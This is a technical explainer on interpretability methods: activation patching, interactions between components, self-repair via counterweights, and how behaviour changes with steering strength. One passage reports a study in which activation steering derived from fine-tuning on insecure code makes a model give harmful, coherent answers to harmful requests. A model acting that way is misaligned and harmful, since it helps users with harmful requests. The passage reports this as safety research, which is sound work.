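The size of the interaction depends on three things. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything else that reaches the same point of the residual stream. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout with respect to the stream, which describes how the later layers bend. Averaging H over the region between the four runs gives H̄, and then

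INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max‖H‖

The interaction is zero if the component or its surroundings don't change between the prompts, or if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, the more the prompts differ, the larger it can be.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all heads by noising and again by denoising, then correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The highest value was 0.996, on a grammar task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different ones. The model and task were the same, so the choice of corrupted prompt accounts for the whole drop. Correlations on the more distant pairs were lower in larger models, falling to 0.15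 for name completion in GPT-2 Medium and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task that asks for a later year.

These results help explain why some earlier comparisons found little difference between noising and denoising. They also raise a doubt about the common practice of checking circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, where the right answer is available. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero throughout, so tests on those 99 could not have exposed a method that confuses the two effects.

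In one experiment, they took six heads with different roles, moved each head's patched activation in steps from its clean to its counterfactual value, and measured the interaction at each step. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, becoming steadily more negative for L9H9 and more positive for L8H6. So moving the activation halfway produces about half the interaction of a full swap, and a smaller move reduces the interaction without changing its share of the effect much, at least if the effect is also roughly proportional to the distance.

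### A straight dose curve can hide an interaction

Suppose the readout depends on a component M and on the rest of the model B, each of which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

Y = M + B + 2MB

Noising M gives an effect of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 4 − 1 = 3. Denoising M gives Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1, so the interaction is 2. If a researcher varies M gradually in the clean run, B stays at 1 and the readout is 1 + 3M, with slope 3. In the corrupted run, B stays at 0 and the readout is M, with slope 1.

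Each line looks like the signature of a component that acts independently and in proportion to its dose. On each line the endpoint, the starting slope and the average slope agree exactly, so attribution patching would pass every accuracy check. Two-thirds of the slope in the clean run nevertheless comes from the interaction. A grid that varies both quantities brings it out:

| | M = 0 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 |
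|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B = 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Every row is straight, but the rows get steeper as B rises. The four corners are enough to calculate the size of the interaction, and the interior points show whether it builds up evenly or sets in at some threshold. Filling in the grid for a real model requires giving a partial dose to the rest of the residual stream as well as to the component. The least compute-intensive version is to trace the component's dose curve twice, once in the clean run and once in the corrupted run, and compare the slopes.

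A single dose curve cannot show whether two components interact, because its bend and the interaction depend on the matrix H in different ways. For a component M that writes to the residual stream, the bend depends on δ_Mᵀ H δ_M, while the interaction with B depends on δ_Mᵀ H δ_B. In the example, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 2. The reverse occurs in Y = M² + B, where the response to M is curved but M and B do not interact.

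Integrated gradients splits the interaction evenly between M and B when it moves the whole input instead of one component. In the example, M and B rise together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to M is 1 + 2B, which averages 2 along the way, so M's score is 2, halfway between the denoising and noising results. By symmetry, B also receives 2. The two scores add up to the total change of 4, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

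The even split here follows from the choice of path, even if it looks fair. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ going from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Moving both along a straight line assigns the whole change to x₁, because it is the smaller throughout. Switching them one at a time and averaging over the two orders assigns half to each. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

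The whole-input version is commonly used to find circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it as EAP-IG for scoring the connections between components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to the components themselves, on the grounds that a single gradient is unreliable where it is close to zero. On many tasks the resulting circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour better than those from single gradients, though circuits chosen by real swaps sometimes do better than both. The completeness guarantee covers the inputs that move along the straight line. Components inside the network may follow curved paths as the input moves, so their scores may not add up to the total.

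Swap scores also aren't additive. In GPT-2 Small on the later-year task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP layer lowered the readout by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. On name completion, patching the 26 heads of the known circuit with corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and reduce it when the circuit is patched, so no single number describes their contribution.

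### Sensitivity and natural variation

A steep curve shows that the readout is sensitive to a component, but how much the component moves the readout on ordinary inputs also depends on how much its activation varies. Suppose component A changes the readout by 5 per unit of activation and typically varies by 0.1, while component B changes it by 1 per unit and varies by 2. On ordinary inputs, A moves the readout by about 0.5 and B by about 2. Pushing each by one unit makes A appear five times as important as B, but one unit is ten times A's usual variation.

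Attribution patching includes this correction because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the paired activations. A curve plotted against s also includes it, but a steering curve plotted against α generally does not. If the steering vector has length one, the slope of the steering curve is a sensitivity. To convert it into an effect on ordinary inputs, we need to know how much the model's activations vary along that direction.

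A swap measures the variation between two chosen prompts, which may not resemble the variation across ordinary text. A component that scores zero because it responds the same way to both prompts may still vary a good deal across other text. A swap can also overstate how much a component usually contributes. Suppose a component is active on one ordinary prompt in a thousand and moves the readout by 5 when active. Its average effect is 5 on contrast pairs built to trigger it but 0.005 over ordinary text, and both averages are correct for the prompts they cover.

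It is harder to say what a component contributes when its activation never varies. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every prompt and adds a constant 6 to the logit difference. Its measured contribution is zero under swaps and attribution patching, but 6 under zero ablation. Whether the neuron counts as contributing depends on whether we want to explain the logit difference on a single prompt, which includes the constant 6, or why the logit difference changes between prompts.

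Even when the slope and natural variation of each component are known, it may not be possible to divide the variance in the readout cleanly between them. If A and B vary independently, they cause a variance of 0.5² + 2² = 4.25, of which A accounts for 6 per cent. If their activations have a correlation of 0.5, the total rises to 5.25. The additional 1, about a fifth of the total, exists only because A and B vary together, so it can't be assigned to either alone. This happens even though the readout is a plain sum, with no interaction between the components.

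## Whether partial doses reveal more than a full swap

A full swap measures a component's effect at a single dose, s = 1. Partial doses are worth measuring only if the effect can build up in different ways before s = 1 and the intermediate states correspond to something the model does. The most detailed test so far concerns self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate for one that researchers have deleted.

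### The argument for graded doses

The argument for partial doses rests on four premises:

1. A full swap adds only one point to the dose-response curve, beyond the unmodified model at s = 0.
2. Components that work differently can have the same effect at s = 1.
3. Their effects differ at some of the doses in between.
4. The activations at those doses mean something to the model, so its response to them is evidence about how it normally works.

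For example, two components might each change the readout by 1 under a full swap. Component A's effect is proportional to the dose, while component B has no effect until the dose s reaches 0.7, after which its effect rises linearly.

| Dose s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Effect of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |

Attribution patching would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, because B's curve starts flat. A mean ablation that happened to land at s = 0.5 would measure half of A's effect and none of B's, and no one could have predicted this from the swap scores alone. One extra measurement at s = 0.5 distinguishes A from B, but it shows only that B's threshold lies between 0.5 and 1.

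The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If the model never enters or uses the state at s = 0.5, B's flat stretch shows only how the model responds to a meaningless input.

### Two explanations of self-repair

Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 70 per cent of what the deleted component had added to the logits. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads copy the right name to the output in the name-completion task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deleted all three, and the right name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight other heads as backups. Deleting the three copying heads and these eight together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

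A deletion alone can't show whether the backups switch on only once the main heads' signal has fallen far enough, like component B, or respond in proportion to that signal all the time, like component A.

Ahmad and colleagues argue for the proportional explanation, responding to an earlier study by Rushing and Nanda that concluded self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Measuring one component while dosing another

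Ahmad and colleagues used the pairs of true and false statements described earlier. Each prompt is a question about whether a statement is true or false and ends with "Answer:", so the next token is the verdict. The readout is the average logit of the right verdict's spellings ("True", "true" and "TRUE" for a true statement) minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's spellings.

They chose the components to test from the model's weights alone. The unembedding shows which tokens a neuron's fixed vector promotes or suppresses, and they looked for vectors that do either to words such as "true", "false", "fake" and "wrong", in any language. They searched single neurons, single output channels of attention heads, and combinations of neurons or channels derived from the weight matrices. They fixed the list before testing any doses.

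They then swapped these directions one at a time in the unmodified model. This confirmed the core, the one or two neurons in each model whose swap removes more than half of the margin. Many other directions promoted truth-related words but either had no effect on the verdict or pushed the model away from the correct one.

To find out what these other directions do when the core's signal weakens, they nested one intervention inside another. Let x be a statement, x′ its partner with the opposite truth value, and r a direction that comes after the core in the network. At dose s, the procedure has three steps:

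1. Run the model on x with the core moved a fraction s of the way to its value on x′, and record the margin for the right verdict.
2. Run the model on x′ with the core moved the same fraction of the way to its value on x, and store the activation of r.
3. Repeat the run on x from step 1, but overwrite r with the stored activation, and record the margin again.

The contribution of r at that dose is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r works against it. Both margins come from runs with the same damage to the core, so the direct effect of that damage cancels out.

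Step 2 also doses the core on the partner prompt, which makes the results easier to interpret. At s = 0.5 the core has the same value on both prompts, so any remaining difference in r between them must have come by another route. At s = 1 the two core values are swapped, and r receives the core's signal in reverse.

### Counterweights, relays and the affine law

On the signed scale λ = 1 − 2s, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of r follows something close to a straight line from the unmodified model (λ = 1) to a full swap (λ = −1):

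E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what r contributes at the midpoint, λ = 0. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through r, and with which sign. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less as that signal weakens. One with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the signal and contributes more as it weakens. The law is called "affine" because that is the mathematical term for a straight line that need not pass through zero.

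One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40, averaged over true and false statements. In the unmodified model it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. At s = 0.5 it contributes −0.39, and at a full swap approximately zero. If an ablation set the core to its halfway value, the neuron's contribution would rise by 0.40, and a researcher could mistake it for a backup that compensates for the ablation. On this account, the neuron is only subtracting less, because the signal it opposes is gone.

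The table shows the result for the core and the steepest counterweight in each model. Contributions are in logits, summed over the two statements in a pair. The last column gives the accuracy of the fitted lines across all tested directions, at doses Ahmad and colleagues kept out of the fit.

| Model | Margin lost when the core is swapped | Counterweight, unmodified model | Counterweight, core fully swapped | R² at held-out doses |
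|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.04 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53.9% | −2.14 | +1.09 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.9% | −5.74 | −1.01 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 56.6% | −1.52 | +0.07 | 0.65 |

Of the 81 candidate directions that come after the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general, because the search selected directions that write truth-related words.

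A slope can be reliable but small. Llama's steepest counterweight lowers a margin of 7.78 by 0.10, and swapping it after a full swap of the core removes only 1.7 per cent of the remaining margin on true statements. The same test on Gemma's steepest counterweight removes 31 per cent. The core also does not always account for most of a direction's contribution. Its median share in the unmodified model was 39 per cent among the directions where Ahmad and colleagues could calculate it.

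They also tested a simpler explanation, that removing a large contribution can make the normalisation before the unembedding magnify everything that is left. This magnification could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the strongest counterweights of three of the models. It also can't explain why some directions went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign. The same counterweights appear in the pretrained versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

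### How much the held-out doses establish

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at s = 0, 0.5 and 1, then ran the model at s = 0.25 and 0.75 to test the line's predictions. The median error was 9 per cent of the direction's response range. The lines needed separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With one shared value, the R² for Mistral fell from 0.65 to −0.41, which is worse than predicting each direction's average.

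An error of 9 per cent is too small for a typical direction to be a switch like component B. The best straight line through B's values at s = 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts an effect of 0.58 at s = 0.75. The true value is 0.17, so the error is more than 40 per cent of the range. But each measured value is an average over several hundred pairs, and pairs that switch at different doses can average out to a smooth slope.

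The evidence that the response is exactly straight is much weaker, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. A quadratic curve through the same three fitted doses predicted the held-out results with about one-sixth of the line's squared error, and joining the measured values on either side of each held-out dose reduced that error to about a quarter. So the responses bend, although allowing for the bend changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. For one strong counterweight in Mistral, the line predicted the held-out values no better than the counterweight's average did.

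Both held-out doses lie between fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. Doses above 1, which go past a full swap, would be a harder test, but the response levels off there. Only 10 of the 68 directions stayed on their line in that range, six of them in Llama. The law therefore covers only the range between the two natural values.

The slopes do have some basis in the weights. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the stream, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Within each model, better-aligned directions tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment predicted the size of a direction's effect in the unmodified model about equally well, so it may reflect general importance rather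 than the slope in particular. Alignment also doesn't show whether a slope is positive or negative, so distinguishing a counterweight from a relay requires an intervention.

These results come from one task, with the verdict read from a single answer token. A model that writes several paragraphs has many chances to correct itself, but these results don't show that it would do so through counterweights.

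### The same test in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on name completion in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had chosen the components and given them roles. The core was L9H6 and L9H9, two heads that copy the answer name. Of the ten known heads that come after them, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labelled as backups. L10H7, which pushes against the answer name, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times the next largest.

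Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The curve for the third, L11H10, fell and then rose within the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L11H10 received the core's signal mainly through L10H7, which they had left free to vary. When they dosed L10H7 together with the core, the curve straightened, and the R² of a linear fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97. This is good evidence for graded doses, because a full swap would have produced one unremarkable number for L11H10, with no sign that L10H7 was involved.

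The figure of seven out of ten depends on how the analysis is set up. All ten heads qualify if the reference run is instead the one used in the true/false experiments. If the fit leaves out the unmodified model, two of the heads no longer qualify, and a head that the core can't affect does. The negative slope of L10H7 is well established, but the slopes of the weaker heads depend more on these choices.

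### Dormant backups and released opposition

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as dormant, which seems to contradict the claim that they respond all the time. They measured how much deleting each head changes the output, first with the three copying heads in place and then with them removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best score calculated from the intact model alone was 0.665. When they instead deleted other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

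A backup can be dormant in this sense and still obey the affine law. Suppose own is 0.1 and γ is −0.1. The backup then contributes 0 in the unmodified model (s = 0), 0.1 when the core is halfway and 0.2 at a full swap, so it starts responding as soon as the core's signal weakens. A backup would refute the law only if its slope at s = 0 were also zero, like component B's. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such components elsewhere, and the on/off comparison can't detect them either, because it has only two points.

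The example also shows that a counterweight doesn't have to oppose the behaviour at any dose. The claim that self-repair is the release of existing opposition therefore fits a neuron that subtracts less, but not a head that starts to add.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these two parts separately in GPT-2 XL. They deleted the ten heads that did most to retrieve the right name. The rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less, 0.51 came from changes in the other heads and MLP layers, and most of the remainder came from the final rescaling. With 20 or more heads deleted, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as the reduced suppression. In the intact model, the suppressing heads lower the answer's logit by only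 0.41, so reducing their suppression can restore little more than that. The contribution from the other heads and MLP layers may still grow in proportion to the damage, but deleting whole heads can't show whether it does.

The amount of repair also depends on model size. In the Pythia family, Gupta and colleagues compared deletions that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. A single deletion score would therefore understate the heads' direct contribution much more in the small model, and comparing the two scores would suggest a difference in the heads that comes from the components around them.

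### The case for the full swap

A full swap supplies only one point, but its defenders reply that the model itself produced the swapped-in activation on a real prompt. A half dose is not guaranteed to match any activation the model produces. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer swaps to ablations partly because swaps tend to keep the model closer to its normal activations. However, the full swap's guarantee covers only the swapped component. After a full swap, a core neuron signals "false" while the rest of the model may still signal "true", and that combination may be no more natural than one with the core at its halfway value.

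Researchers can also get more information by making different swaps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that swapping whole components cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching, which changes only what one chosen component receives from another, can tell them apart. Counterweights, which cancel another component's signal, belong to the second arrangement, so full swaps can identify them. In the true/false experiment, too, full swaps were enough to show that counterweights oppose the verdict in the unmodified model and oppose it less once the core has been swapped. The partial doses were needed only to show that the opposition fades gradually.

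Different mechanisms can produce the same effect under a full swap (s = 1), but this is a problem only for some questions. If a researcher wants to know whether a component carries the difference between two prompts, components A and B should get equal scores, because both carry it to the same extent. Their different mechanisms matter to someone who wants to explain how a component works, or who plans to weaken it without completely replacing its signal.

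Partial doses can also create differences that don't come from the component. In an example from GPT-2 Medium, Heimersheim and Nanda show that a readout based on the answer's rank changes only when the answer overtakes another token. This makes even a component with a proportional effect appear to act abruptly. The logit difference avoids this problem, but not the nonlinearity that later layers introduce. A full swap needs no assumption about the path between the component's two natural values. When the component outputs a vector, a straight line is only one possible path, and a curved one could give different intermediate results but must give the same final result.

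The most serious objection to partial doses is that a halfway state may not mean anything. Suppose a head's output identifies a landmark. A point halfway between its output for the Eiffel Tower and its output for the Colosseum may not identify any landmark. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome" at s = 0.7, that may only be where later layers switch from responding to the mixture as one landmark to responding to it as the other. The model might never use a state near that threshold on ordinary text. The objection has less force for the core neurons in the true/false experiment. Their activations vary from pair to pair, so a value halfway between two statements may well occur naturally on a third. This would be easy to check by comparing the partial doses with each neuron's activations on other prompts.

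A graded curve also takes more computation than a full swap because each dose needs a separate run. In the Llama experiment, swapping 20 directions on both statements of 532 pairs takes about 21,000 runs, and testing eight doses takes about 170,000, not counting the runs that all the directions share. The on/off comparison takes more runs per component than a swap but fewer than a curve. Gong and colleagues needed two evaluations for each of 141 candidate heads, plus two that all the heads shared.

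### Which procedure suits which question

| Question | Better procedure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does this component carry the difference between two prompts? | Full swap | The answer does not depend on the path between the two activations |
| Which components in a large network deserve closer study? | Full swap, or a gradient estimate of one | A curve for every component costs too much |
| Which components become important when another fails? | The same deletion with the other component present and absent | Two states are enough to show that the effect has grown |
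| Does a backup switch on, or does it respond in proportion? | Several doses between 0 and 1 | Both give the same result at the endpoints |
| What happens if the component's signal is weakened by 30 per cent? | Partial doses around s = 0.3 | The endpoint does not determine the effect there |
| How does a component encode one of several distinct items? | Full swaps between several items | A mixture of two items may have no meaning |

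The two procedures work well in sequence, with full swaps used first to find the important components and graded doses then used to plot response curves for the few whose mechanism matters. Adding a single dose at s = 0.5 takes little compute, but it can mislead because a steep S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 has exactly half its full effect there, just as a proportional response does. At s = 0.25, the S-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate attribution patching gives a readout of about 0.05, while a proportional response gives 0.25.

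## Why behaviour rises, levels off or turns back as steering grows

Most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested responded roughly in proportion to the dose up to a full swap, then levelled off. Steering experiments often push much further, and their curves tend to rise, flatten and in many cases turn back, so that a stronger push produces less of the behaviour. These shapes can come from later steps as well as from the steered component. The added vector passes through later layers, a normalisation step, the softmax and a scoring procedure before the behaviour is measured, and each of these can bend the curve.

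### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the curves for a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, each representing a concept, such as lower-case letters or capitals. Every context contains tokens from only one group. The probability of the next token depends only on the context's concept, and each token is most likely after a context of its own concept.

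The model stores one vector h for each context, and a matrix W converts that vector into logits. It has no attention heads or MLPs. Training is assumed to be perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. The steering vector v is the usual difference between the average h for contexts of the target concept and the average h for other contexts.

The steered logits are W(h + αv), so each logit changes in a straight line as α grows. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, which the softmax ignores, the slope for token z is

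M(z) = average of log p(z | context) over target contexts − the same average over the other contexts

This is the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. After the softmax, the probability of z is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where p(z) is its probability without steering and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The slope of this curve is

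dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above this average and loses it once they are below. Steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so M̄ rises with α and eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest log-odds of all. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. Off-target tokens peak earlier than target tokens because M̄ overtakes them first. Some peak at a negative α and only decline under positive steering.

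### The peak in a three-token example

Suppose a prompt has three possible next tokens, "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Steering towards joy with strength α adds 0, α and 2α to their logits. Their probabilities are then proportional to 0.90, 0.09e^α and 0.01e^(2α).

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
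| "happy" | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| "ecstatic" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Both joy tokens | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" peaks when the average log-odds reach its own value of 1. This happens when "table" and "ecstatic" are equally likely, because their log-odds are equally far on either side of 1. Setting 0.90 = 0.01e^(2α) gives α = ½ ln 90, or about 2.25. Beyond that point "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic", although its lead over "table" keeps growing at the same rate. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "happy" would see the behaviour turn back while steering was still pushing the output towards joy.

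The combined probability of the two joy tokens follows an S-shaped curve that never turns back. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total probability always rises with α in their model, but the curve need not be a symmetrical S. The log of the concept's odds grows at a rate equal to the average log-odds inside the concept minus the average outside it. In the example, this rate rises from 1.1 at α = 0 to 1.9 at α = 5, as "ecstatic" replaces "happy".

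### The cost in prediction quality

Steering also changes how well the model predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy measures this as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the increase in cross-entropy is

ΔCE ≈ ½α² × (variance of the log-odds, averaged over contexts)

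The increase in cross-entropy has no linear term in α because perfect training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum, where the slope is zero. Weak steering therefore raises the cross-entropy only slightly. In the three-token example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of a joy token by one percentage point and the cross-entropy by 0.0006. Doubling α to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in probability but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, to about 0.0025.

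The paper concludes that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall, but its proof covers only small α in a perfectly trained model, tested on data like its training data. A real model is not exactly at a minimum of its training loss, so a small amount of steering in some direction could in principle improve its predictions.

### What normalisation does at large α

In a real transformer, the logits can't keep growing in straight lines. If we add αv to the residual stream h, the stream after the last layer is

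h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) collects everything the later layers add, including their response to the steering. Each of these layers reads a normalised copy of the stream, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes, whereas αv does not. A final normalisation then rescales the whole sum to a standard size before the unembedding. As α grows, h and R(α) become negligible and only the direction of v is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach a limit that depends on v but not on the prompt, provided that the steering vector is added at every position.

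A small example shows how early this begins. Let h have length 100 and v length 10, at right angles to each other, and ignore R(α). If normalisation rescales the sum to length one, its two parts are:

| α | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part along v | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Part along h | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The part along v is nearly proportional to α up to about α = 5 and then levels off, so a logit difference that depends on v levels off too, before the softmax has any effect. Going from α = 20 to α = 50 adds only 0.09 along v but removes more than half of what remains of h, so the extra steering does little for the target behaviour and mostly removes information about the prompt.

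### How well the predictions held

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared these shapes with measurements from eleven models, ranging from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

Peaks in single-token probabilities appeared in every model family. The plots for each combination of model and concept show the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most of their probabilities rose and then fell, but a few kept rising. At middle layers, nearly all the plotted tokens belonged to the target concept, so these plots don't test whether off-target tokens peak first. With steering at early layers, the tokens that peaked or came to dominate were less often related to the concept. Under the theory, the tokens with the highest log-odds should dominate at large α. This was true at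 the final layer but not in general at intermediate ones.

As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around α = 0. It flattened at large positive or negative α, which is expected if the output no longer depends on the prompt.

The least reliable prediction was that the presence of a whole concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, which the researchers describe as "more often true than false". They tested this by generating 32 completions for each of twelve prompts at every strength and asking another language model whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and more erratic in early layers and in Llama 2. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the concept faded from the text.

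In another case, the curve for "evil" in a small Gemma model rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from the judge wrongly counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Rewriting the judge's instructions to exclude such words removed most of that rise, with the model and steering unchanged.

### Inverted U-curves and the loss of coherence

When judges score how well an answer expresses a trait, the score often rises and then falls as steering grows. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, pirates and other stock characters, famous scientists and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

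Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Scores for a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept rising with stronger steering, perhaps because formatting such as double spacing doesn't require the sentences to make sense.

For a vegan persona, the position of the peak also depended on how many examples Bas and Novak used to build the vector. Vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving up to higher ones. They attribute this to averaging over more data, which makes the vector more stable. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of examples grew. If they didn't rescale the vectors, the same coefficient made a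 smaller change when the vector came from a larger dataset, which would move the peak to a higher coefficient even if the vector were no better.

As steering grows, a rising trait and falling coherence can together produce a peak that neither curve has alone. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report counts that show this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the original model at its first 16 layers. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests and counted an answer as misaligned if one judge score marked it as harmful and another as coherent.

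| α | Coherent answers | Answers both harmful and coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 |
| 2 | not stated | 27 |
| 2.5 | not stated | 117 |
| 3 | 63 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

The last column rises and falls like the trait scores reported by Bas and Novak. Cao and colleagues warn against taking the fall as a sign that strong steering makes the model safe again, because the model at α = 5 was hardly producing answers at all. One output at α = 3 opened with the same formatting marker four times in a row.

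Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the percentage of coherent answers that were harmful. This was 0.3 per cent at α = 1 and 63 per cent at α = 3, even though the headline count fell by two-thirds between α = 2.5 and α = 3. However, the 63 requests that still received coherent answers at α = 3 may not be typical of the 313.

Incoherent answers also tend to be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) finds that steered answers with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for those scoring 5. The paper treats this as evidence that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. However, a garbled answer can be marked wrong even if the model still represents the right one internally. The correlation between coherence and correctness across individual answers was modest, at about 0.30 in both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter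 Llama model.

### Other shapes in one model

Some curves are neither an S nor an inverted U. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits in the same model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew as steering increased, then collapsed sharply. Steering for eagerness to use tools worsened performance at intermediate strengths, then produced a new, stable kind of output at high strengths. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only made the model ask the user for input less often, and no other action replaced those requests.

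The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of the added vector as well as its length. Its evidence is that at α = 3 the model stayed coherent with the autonomy vector but lost coherence with the deference vector. But the autonomy vector has length 10.58 and the deference vector 28.54, so at α = 3 the added vectors had lengths of about 32 and 86. This difference in length alone could explain the result. Testing the paper's claim would require adding both vectors at the same length.

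Despite these differences, steering methods can be compared at the same level of coherence instead of the same coefficient. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this with a binary search for the coefficient α that gives a target coherence, starting with the range 0 to 10 and stopping when the range is narrower than 0.01. It then estimates trait expression at the target coherence from the nearest measurements on either side. This assumes that coherence only falls as α rises. If coherence drops and then recovers, as it might for a trait like tool-use eagerness, several coefficients could give the target coherence, and the search would find only one.

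### How the readout changes the shape

In the three-token example, one intervention produces several different curves. The logit of "happy" minus the logit of "table" is α − 2.3, a straight line. The probability of a joy token follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. If the model always picks its most probable token, it writes "table" below α = 2.25 and "ecstatic" above it, so a judge's verdict on whether the output expresses joy switches from no to yes at that point. "Happy" is never the most probable token, so it never appears in the text.

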